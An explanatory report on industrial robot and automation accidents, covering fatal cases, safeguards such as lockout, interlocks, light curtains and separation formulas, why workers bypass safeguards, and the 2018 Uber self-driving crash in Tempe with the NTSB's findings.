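The Michigan Occupational Safety and Health Administration (MIOSHA), the state's workplace safety agency, has not published a finding. MIOSHA's *2025 Fatality Information* says that a motorized arm pinned a repairman to a conveyor, but the entry reflects only the first report the agency received. In July 2026 a spokesperson would say only that the "case remains open", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026). In August, Novosti still described the investigation as unfinished.

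Whatever the cause, making the washer safe was not enough to protect Adams. The gantry also needed to be without power, or held still by a working safeguard, while he was underneath it.

### Why a robot is standing still

Somebody looking at a motionless robot often can't tell why it isn't moving. The reason determines whether it is safe to approach.

| State of the robot | Why it is still | What can make it move |
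|---|---|---|
| Paused | A stop command or a fault has interrupted the program | A restart command, possibly from someone who cannot see the worker |
| Waiting for a signal | The program is active but has reached a step that depends on a sensor or another machine | The signal, without anyone pressing a button |
| Stalled | Something blocks the arm while its drives keep pushing | Removal of the obstacle |
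| Without power | The drives have no energy supply | Nothing in the program, though an unsupported arm may still drop |

The robot in Goseong was apparently paused. If the programmer's guess is right, the gantry at Dundee was waiting for a signal, like the robot in OSHA's example that resumed when a worker cleaned its sensor's reflector. The die-casting robot in 1984 had stalled, and it was dangerous while it stood still. A robot can carry out the next step of its program unless its power is off, and even then a worker needs to know that nobody will turn the power back on.

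Workers can also be wrong about which robots are off. In 2021 an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin started work on three robots without realising that only two had been shut down. The third pinned the engineer against a surface and drew blood, according to two unnamed witnesses whose account in *The Information* was reported by Fortune (2023). The engineer survived after a colleague pressed an emergency stop.

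A death at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015 shows that a stopped machine is not necessarily safe. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes the driverless forklift involved, which used lasers to navigate the warehouse. When its sensors detected an obstruction, it stopped and sounded an alarm. Once the obstruction was gone, it restarted automatically unless someone had activated the emergency stop.

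A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard the alarm and went to the forklift. Investigators believe he tried to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without using the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensor could not detect him. Removing the plastic restarted the forklift, and its forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

### How far the pattern goes

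The clearest common factor in the five main cases is non-routine work. Williams was filling in for an automated system, the die-casting operator was probably clearing scrap, and the other three were dealing with faults, adjustments or maintenance. Layne's count of American deaths fits this pattern, since most of those workers died during maintenance.

Injury figures are less one-sided. Sanderson and colleagues cite a study of 36 robot accidents in Sweden. Fifteen happened during repair, programming or setup, and 14 during normal operation. Robots presumably spend far more hours in normal operation, so repair, programming and setup were probably still more dangerous per hour.

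Mistaking a still robot for one that is switched off explains only some of the deaths. It fits the forklift case and may fit the one in Dundee. But the worker in 2018 had just watched the robots run, and the die-casting robot was in automatic operation. In Goseong, the victim may have known that the robot was only paused and relied on other people not to restart it.

The victims had little chance to react. Sanderson and colleagues note that in the 1984 case and all four Japanese ones, the robot struck the worker from behind and pushed him against other equipment. All five were experienced and trained, and had gone in to fix what they saw as a problem. Five cases are too few for a general rule, but the danger of being trapped follows from how robots work. An arm that loads a press or a washer has to move right up to it, and a worker fixing something there may be standing between the two.

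That left any rescue to other people, who often came too late or did not know what to do. Nobody found Williams for half an hour. In 1984 the operator of the next machine could not see the accident and went to look only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Colleagues then failed to move the robot with its teach pendant, and the director of manufacturing freed the man with a pendant from another robot. Posch describes a similar problem in the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker. Urada had climbed over the safety fence instead of opening it. Opening it would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues did not know this.

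Mobile robots fit less well into the pattern of repair workers being caught inside a cell. A vehicle may hit someone walking down a shared aisle while doing an ordinary job, with no reason to think about the robot. The forklift death is an exception, because the dock coordinator was clearing a blockage.

Remote-controlled demolition robots also differ in that they move on an operator's commands. Schoonover and colleagues describe two operators who were injured by their own machines. One wore the controller at his waist and bumped it against the machine while moving the power cable. The machine then pinned him against a wall. The other was standing in a tight space between an excavation wall and his machine when he tried to press its breaker harder into the concrete. A stabilising leg lifted off the ground, the machine shifted and the leg came down on his foot.

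## What is meant to stop a factory robot, and why does it fail?

Most safeguards are good at stopping a robot when somebody enters its cell, but much worse at keeping it stopped while that person is inside. Very few free a person the arm has already pinned. Lockout keeps a robot stopped, but workers can't use it while looking for a fault that appears only when the robot is running.

### Lockout and gate interlocks

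To lock out a robot, a worker switches off its energy supplies, locks the switches off with a personal padlock and keeps the key. The worker must also release or block stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm. After that, a colleague at the control panel can't restart the robot, even without knowing that someone is in the robot's work area.

Lockout protects workers only if people do it every time, including for jobs that take only a minute. In February 2024, a robot arm at a Kansas plant broke six ribs of a worker who was adjusting it. Nobody had locked the robot out, according to RecallCheck's *Spears Caney Inc*, which reproduces the injury report. OSHA slides show 1,878 citations under the lockout rule in fiscal year 2021, compared with 1,279 under the main machine-guarding rule. Those figures cover all machinery, but they suggest that employers often neglect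 lockout.

A gate interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate, so it takes no extra effort to use, but it doesn't lock out the energy supply. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* reproduces an OSHA case study of a car-parts plant where opening the gates turned off the robots and the rotating tables between them without isolating their energy supplies. The machinery could start again once somebody closed the gate.

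An interlock detects whether a door is closed, but not whether anyone is inside. On 5 February 2019, according to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the worker, who went to hospital with ruptured intestines. Because the door was closed, the interlock gave the same signal as it would for an empty cell. The summary doesn't record why the worker closed the door or what started the arm. Perhaps the laser would run only with the door shut, and the worker needed to see it running.

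Someone outside can also restart a robot without knowing that a colleague is in its enclosure. On 2 December 2024 an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes how a colleague, unaware that he was still inside, closed the door and reset the machine from the control panel. The interlock protected him only until the reset, and the robot restarted and killed him. The death in Goseong also followed such a restart.

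A key-transfer system can keep a robot stopped while a worker is inside the gate. Removing the key stops the robot, and only that key opens the gate, so the worker takes it inside. The system fails if a spare key is within reach, because someone else can use it to restart the robot.

Some people enter a robot's cell without opening the gate. After a death in March 2004, investigators found the cell's gates closed. SafetyNow's *Warehouse automation robots AGVs and worker interaction safety fatality file* reports OSHA's explanation that the worker may have climbed the fence or crawled through an opening for the conveyor. Products have to leave the cell, and an opening that fits a large product may also fit a person.

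### Light curtains and scanners

A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and a laser scanner watches an area, often near the floor. Both stop the robot when something enters the field they monitor. Because the robot needs time to stop, they must be far enough away from it. Motion and Mechatronics gives the formula in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the international standard for these distances:

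S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the total time until the dangerous movement ends. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it responds, and Z covers any further allowances.

The result is only as accurate as the assumed speed. The previous edition, ISO (2010), used speeds for walking and arm movements but did not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone who trips and falls towards the robot may reach it before it stops.

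A light curtain across the entrance also detects a person only while they are crossing it. Once they are through, the beams are clear again and a reset can start the robot. A scanner that covers the floor inside can block the restart, but only if the person is within its field. The driverless forklift in Washington State had a similar blind spot under its raised forks.

Sometimes the control system is designed to ignore the sensor for part of the robot's cycle, such as while a pallet passes through the light curtain. OSHA calls this muting. A person who enters with the pallet may not trigger a stop. Small body parts are also difficult to detect, and *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* calls for guards and sensors that detect individual extremities.

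### Working inside with the power on

A programmer who is teaching a robot has to stand near it while it moves. The robot should then be in manual mode, and the programmer should hold a three-position enabling switch, usually built into the teach pendant. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

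The enabling switch protects people only if the programmer holding it notices the danger, so a second person in the cell depends on the programmer's attention. The switch also can't distinguish a deliberate command from an accidental one. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* describes a 1994 death at Superior Industries International. A worker was holding the robot controls while he bent over a wheel to check some settings. He apparently activated the robot himself, and it came in to remove the wheel and crushed him against it. The report doesn't specify whether the controls had an enabling switch, but if they did, he may have been holding it in the position that allowed movement.

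Manual mode limits the robot's speed to 250 millimetres a second, which gives an alert worker time to step away, but a slow arm can still press hard on someone who is trapped.

Some faults do not appear at low speed. OSHA's glossary includes "attended program verification", in which a person inside the robot's space checks the program at full programmed speed. The worker then loses the extra time to react that reduced speed provides, and depends much more on the enabling switch.

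Workers may also skip manual mode and have someone else run the machine. In December 2022, a technician in Nebraska was adjusting a spring on a robotic welding carousel. According to the report reproduced by RecallCheck, he asked the operator to turn the table so he could watch the problem. As the table rotated, the leg of the welder hit the thigh of the technician, who could see the danger but did not have the controls.

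### The emergency stop

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, gets to the button and presses it. A colleague standing beside the controls can do this, as in the Tesla engineer's case in Austin. The button helps least in the most common kind of fatal accident described so far, in which the robot's arm pins a worker who is alone, out of sight or unable to reach the button.

The first obstacle is time, because a fast arm will usually have hit the worker before a colleague can react. Pressing the stop button quickly can still shorten how long the arm pushes against the worker. That might have helped the die-casting operator in 1984 if anyone had been able to see him.

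The victim usually can't press the emergency stop button either. A programmer may have one in hand, since teach pendants normally include it, but a worker who goes in to clear scrap or clean a sensor has little reason to carry a pendant. Reaching for a switch can also be dangerous. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) mentions a worker who reached under a driverless vehicle for a safety switch. The vehicle moved and a wheel ran over his hand.

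Stopping the arm also doesn't free a pinned worker, because an electric robot typically has brakes that hold the arm in position when the power goes off. At Dundee, an electrician had to raise the arm. Rescuers need to know before an accident how to release the brakes or move the robot away.

### Robots without a fence

Collaborative robots need safeguards that work with people nearby. The two main methods are speed and separation monitoring, which prevents contact with a moving robot, and power and force limiting, which allows contact but limits the force.

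In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops as they approach. When everyone has left, it may resume without anyone pressing a button. The minimum distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. Certifico quotes its definition of the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any dangerous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The formula is:

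S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 metres a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The last column shows the results if the robot takes twice as long to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Stops in 0.3 s | Stops in 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
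| S_h | The person's movement while the system reacts and the robot stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about the position of the person (Z_d) and of the robot (Z_r) | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
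| S | Minimum separation | 1.19 m | 1.82 m |

The required distance grows from about 1.2 to 1.8 metres, mostly because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. A heavier workpiece or worn brakes could lengthen the stop in this way. If nobody updated the 1.2-metre setting, the robot would hit the person at more than half its original speed in the worst case the formula allows for. OSHA's manual therefore tells employers to keep checking how well a robot stops and whether its safety distances are still right.

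The formula also explains why these robots slow down before they stop. At half the speed, with the same braking force, the robot in the first example would need to be about 0.8 metres from a person. At its original speed, it would need to be 1.75 metres from someone running at three metres a second, which is more than a system set up for walking provides.

Power and force limiting restricts how hard a robot can hit or press a person, so it does not depend on detecting the person at a distance. Some robots are too light and slow to do much harm, and others have sensors in their joints that detect contact and stop the arm. The specification sets force and pressure limits for each region of the body, meant to avoid pain. It distinguishes transient contact, in which the person can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part against something. Contact with the face,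 temples and throat should not happen.

These limits apply to the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. The same force produces ten times the pressure on a tenth of the area, so a harmless arm can become dangerous when it holds a sharp piece of metal. OSHA warns that even a robot that lifts three kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications. Somebody may raise the speed or fit a heavier tool after the contact tests. Inspectors can look for such changes by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the safety settings, with those from the previous inspection.

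Injury data don't yet show how well either method works. Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio from 2001 to 2020 and classed 75.7% of them as involving robotic arms in collaborative applications. But that category was broad and included ordinary assembly, material handling and welding. Purpose-built collaborative robots were hardly on the market in the early years of the period. About a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and 85% involved no more than seven days off work. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, but the change in risk can't be calculated without data on working hours.

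### What the 2025 standard changed

In February 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011. The Association for Advancing Automation, the trade body that helped lead nearly eight years of work on the revision, announced it in RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025).

The revision brings the rules for collaborative robots, previously in ISO/TS 15066, into the main standard. OEM Magazine also lists new cybersecurity requirements, new classes of robot with matching tests, and explicit requirements for functional safety, meaning how reliably the control system must perform a protective action such as a stop. *Warning! Explicit Content*, a Machine Design article by a robot maker, says the biggest change is that the standard now states requirements that careful readers previously had to infer. Its example is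 a safety factor for lifting, and the author knows of no trouble caused by leaving it out. Parts of the revision therefore seem to record what good manufacturers already did.

That should help less careful ones, but a standard does not cover every factory. The US version of the 2011 rules dealt mainly with new installations, so older cells could keep older safeguards. Enforcement was also rare. OSHA's slides show only two citations from 2020 to 2022 that referred to robot industry standards, and both followed deaths.

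Legged and humanoid robots raise a problem that these safeguards were not designed for. The first part of the standard covers robots for industrial environments and treats each as an incomplete machine to be built into a larger installation (ISO, 2025). Cutting the power to an arm bolted to the floor is usually safe because the base holds it up. A two-legged robot must keep driving its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power may make it fall on someone nearby.

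A robot 1.7 metres tall could hit someone about 1.7 metres away as it fell. The separation formula has no term for this, and the 1.2 metres in the example would be too short. The robot could crouch or sit down before switching off, but this takes time, and its motors have to stay on until it finishes. Designers still need an agreed definition of a safe stop for such a machine, and a way to test such a stop when the robot is carrying a load or has already lost its balance.

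### Why people bypass safeguards

Even a well-designed safeguard does nothing if somebody has disabled it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from two German surveys, which cover industrial machinery in general and have no separate figure for robots.

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 940 people connected with metalworking, most of them safety specialists or inspectors. On average, they estimated that about 37% of safeguards were bypassed permanently or temporarily. The companies' own safety specialists put it at just under a third.

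*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. A permanent bypass is particularly dangerous because it also affects people who do not know about it.

The lower figure does not prove that the problem has shrunk. The newer survey covered more industries, and its estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 39.6%, slightly above the earlier metalworking figure. Both surveys also rely on estimates, and the newer one recruited people partly through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people already interested in the subject. Together, the surveys support only a rough estimate of a quarter to a third of machines.

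Production pressure is a large part of why people bypass safeguards. In the 2006 survey, 43% of the reasons people gave concerned time, including faster work, pressure to perform and higher output. Half of the respondents in the newer survey said that a superior had been aware of a bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and respondents were twice as likely to report that a bypass had caused an accident (36.8% against 17.9%). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that bypassing involves more than the carelessness of a few workers.

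Unnecessary stops give people another reason to bypass safeguards. A sensor that stops the line for a passing forklift or a swinging cable reduces output without protecting anybody. The surveys don't measure how often this leads to a bypass, but when DGUV asked what would help, the most popular answer, chosen by 72.4%, was intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can distinguish people from machinery. However, only 14.9% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed light curtains and similar devices, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as interlocked gates.

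The most difficult reason to address is that some faults can be seen only while the machine is moving. A technician who opens the gate to look at a jam stops the movement that causes it. If the manufacturer has provided no safe way to watch the machine run, the technician must either guess at the fault or defeat the interlock. Respondents named troubleshooting most often (63.3%) as a task for which people bypass safeguards, ahead of setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Robots also kill people most often during these tasks.

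In 58% of the 202 cases of bypassing that Apfeld and colleagues examined in detail, the machine dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment is not the main cause. Some suppliers explained how to bypass the safeguards and provided the tools, according to a DGUV press release about the study. In the newer survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff bypass safeguards at their company, most often during installation and testing.

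It is less clear how many injuries result. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports about 10,000 a year in Germany, again based on the newer survey. In the 2006 survey, experts attributed almost a quarter of all workplace accidents to bypassing. *A survey on bypassing protective devices and guards in Poland* cites a British analysis of 100 accident reports that put the share at only 12.4%. The experts may have overestimated the share, or the people who wrote the reports may have left out bypasses that would have embarrassed their employers.

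Telling workers not to bypass the interlock won't solve the troubleshooting problem, because they still have to find the fault. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests giving machines special control modes for such work, with an enabling switch or a control that the worker must keep pressing. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* considers a machine itself unsafe if it gives people a strong incentive to bypass its safeguards. On that view, a robot cell in which a technician can't safely watch a fault happen has a design defect, even if every interlock works.

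## What happened in Tempe, where a test driver was the emergency brake?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her but never braked hard. Uber had designed it to leave the most urgent braking to the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who looked up too late.

### The last six seconds

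The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which used radar, cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It was travelling in the right-hand lane of Mill Avenue, just under the 45 mph limit. Herzberg, who was 49, came from the median on its left. There was no crosswalk, but the road was dry and lit by street lights, and the system reported no sensor failure.

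The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
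| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |

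Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up about five seconds later. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed slightly, mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### Four design choices

The system classified each object and assigned it a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along its lane for a vehicle. It then predicted the object's path by combining that goal with the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history.

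Uber had not programmed the software to treat pedestrians away from a crosswalk as people who might intend to cross the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. Uber could have foreseen the problem, because its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators said they routinely met people crossing between junctions. The company also trained operators with motorised dummies that moved into the road.

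The system also discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. When Herzberg's classification changed from "vehicle" to "unknown object", the software treated her as a new, stationary object. After reclassifying her as a "bicycle", it soon predicted that she would ride along the next lane. Discarding the history was probably the more damaging choice. The lane widths and her recorded positions suggest that she was walking at a steady speed of about 1.7 metres a second. A system that extended her path in a straight line, however it classified her, could have predicted the collision more than three seconds ahead.

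The other two choices governed what happened once the system registered an emergency, meaning that to avoid a crash it would have to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or increase its braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so the system withheld braking for one second. During that time it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the delay.

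An earlier alert would probably not have been enough, because it would have given Vasquez only 1.2 seconds to react. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took three seconds to take control when the system warned her that it was disengaging, though she might have reacted faster in an emergency.

If a crash was still unavoidable after the one-second delay, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

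Removing only one of these last two rules would have made little difference in Tempe. Without the delay, the system would have calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid the crash within its limits, and would still have slowed only gently. If the delay had remained but the system had been allowed to brake hard afterwards, it would have had 0.2 seconds to do so, enough to slow the car by about 3 mph at most.

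### How much braking would have helped

When the system registered the emergency, the car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres a second. The recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from Herzberg. If a car brakes at a constant rate a from speed v over a distance d, its speed at the end is:

√(v² − 2ad)

Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² over 22 metres would have slowed the car from 19.2 m/s to √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22), or 7.8 m/s. It would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph, with a fifth of the energy of the actual impact.

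This assumes full braking at once, but the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. If braking builds up at a rate j from an initial speed v, the speed after t seconds is v − ½jt² and the distance covered is vt − jt³/6. With j at 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car would have reached Herzberg before then, after just over 1.2 seconds, still travelling at about 35 mph.

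| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the car actually did | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | None; the car stops less than two metres short |

The last row uses 0.92 g, the average deceleration that police found the car could achieve on that road. At that rate, the car could still have stopped in time when the system registered the emergency, but only with full braking and almost no delay. Because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, removing the suppression alone would have reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg by only about 4 mph.

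These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly to commands, that the car does not swerve, and that it was not already braking. But the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for the turn. If braking had built up from that rate, the car would have reached Herzberg at about 31 mph instead of 35.

The estimates also leave out Herzberg's own movement. A car braking at 7 m/s² would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, and she would have walked another 0.7 metres by then. The car struck her slightly to the passenger side of its centre, and she was walking towards that side, so the extra distance might have put her close to the edge of its path.

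### The person who was meant to brake

Uber told its operators to watch both the road and the system, with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. They also had to note unusual events on a tablet. Vasquez had completed this 11-mile loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's records also gave little reason to expect such a crash. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the test car.

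The camera facing Vasquez showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

Before setting off, Vasquez had taken a phone from her backpack and put it in the console. According to a streaming service's records, her account played a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet recorded no input near the time of the crash.

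Marc Green, a critic of the investigation who has worked as an expert witness, reports in *Death By Uber 4* that the driver gave another explanation, that she was using the messaging app Slack for work. The phone in the console was out of the camera's view, so the records don't prove what she was looking at during each glance, but they make the television show the most likely explanation.

The NTSB described Vasquez's 26.5-second look as deliberate distraction and also attributed her inattention to automation complacency. Both can be true, because she chose to put the phone there, and dozens of uneventful laps may have made that choice feel safe.

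Until autumn 2017, Uber sent out each test car with two people, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat recording events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one operator, because a new tablet made note-taking easier and it could run more cars that way. Vasquez began her training in the passenger seat and switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. A colleague beside her might have seen Herzberg and, more importantly, would very likely have noticed a phone playing television long before that night.

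Uber could also have found out from its own video, but supervisors rarely watched it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the real number of violators was probably higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

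### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo had left the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

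Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, partly because braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Those results come from the manufacturer and assume sensors that work perfectly. Volvo's system was designed to handle pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was travelling at about that speed or slightly faster. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the simulation. A standard XC90 driven at the crash speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

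Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have saved Herzberg even if the operator never looked up. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by disabling this system without fully replacing it. After Uber also removed the second operator, one person's attention was the only protection against a software error.

### What the NTSB concluded and Uber changed

In its final report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed five contributing factors:

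- Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- Uber's oversight of its operators was ineffective.
- Uber lacked adequate ways of dealing with automation complacency.
- Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed the road outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated-vehicle testing sufficiently.

The board attributed the three failings at Uber to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for the risks of road testing. Arizona did not require developers to apply for approval before testing with a person in the car. The board recommended that the state require this, and that applicants explain how they would deal with inattentive operators.

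Tests of Herzberg's blood found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment. The board said this might explain why she crossed in front of an approaching car, but it could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake. A brick pattern on the median looked like a path to the place where she crossed, although signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

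Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When the company resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had changed all four of the design choices:

| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| No assumed goal of crossing for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Crossing between junctions is a possible goal |
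| A new classification erased the tracking history | The system keeps all earlier positions |
| Braking suppressed for one second | No suppression |
| No hard braking merely to soften an impact | Hard braking even if a crash is unavoidable |

It also let braking build up faster, raising the limit to 20 m/s³. If the system had still registered the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph under the new limit. Recognising her earlier would have helped far more. In Uber's own simulation, the new software identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. But the engineers knew this crash well by then, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would have handled a different unusual pedestrian.

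Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber had moved its radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority, so the technical obstacles had been solvable. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but its cars were driving at little more than half their former top speed.

Uber again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time behind the wheel to four hours a shift and set up a separate safety department. Of these changes, the camera probably best addressed the failure in Tempe, because it did not depend on a manager deciding to review old video.

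### Who was to blame?

In March 2019, prosecutors said they did not plan to charge Uber, and Vasquez was the only one to face a criminal case. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the charge carried at least a year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

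Critics of this outcome often use the term "moral crumple zone". Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses it for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish posted the first version of the paper in April 2016, two years before the crash.

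Elish's concept fits Vasquez's case only in part. Vasquez had no say in how the software predicted paths, when it braked or how many people sat in the car. But she did control where she looked, and the brake pedal worked. The concept explains why it was troubling that she alone was prosecuted, but it doesn't show that she bore no responsibility.

Green objects to the NTSB's wording. The board described at length how badly people monitor reliable automation and how Uber had put Vasquez in that position, yet it named her inattention as the probable cause and treated Uber's decisions as contributing factors. Green suspects that investigators simply label the human action closest in time to the crash the "probable cause." He cites a review of 27 accidents the NTSB investigated, in 26 of which it named a human as the cause. He argues that if closeness in time were the rule, Herzberg's crossing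 and the software's failure should have qualified too.

He is right that the wording can mislead. The board does not assign blame, but many readers will take "probable cause" to mean "the person at fault". Uber had far more time than Vasquez to prevent the crash, and knew that other operators had used their phones. The 18 violations Uber found also support his view that the problem went beyond one careless employee. His criticism is less fair to the report as a whole, because much of its analysis covers Uber's failings.

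The main counterargument is that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving towards a colleague in dark clothing saw her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Because drivers do not usually look outside their lane in a bend, the NTSB counted from the point where the car left the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact and 74 metres from the crash site. Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from there, and the board calculated that an operator could still have stopped the car by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point.

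That figure looks cautious. The board seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time left before impact. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one moving at constant speed, so the operator could have started braking later and still stopped in time. From about 45 mph, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, which left the operator about 2.6 seconds to notice Herzberg and apply the brakes fully.

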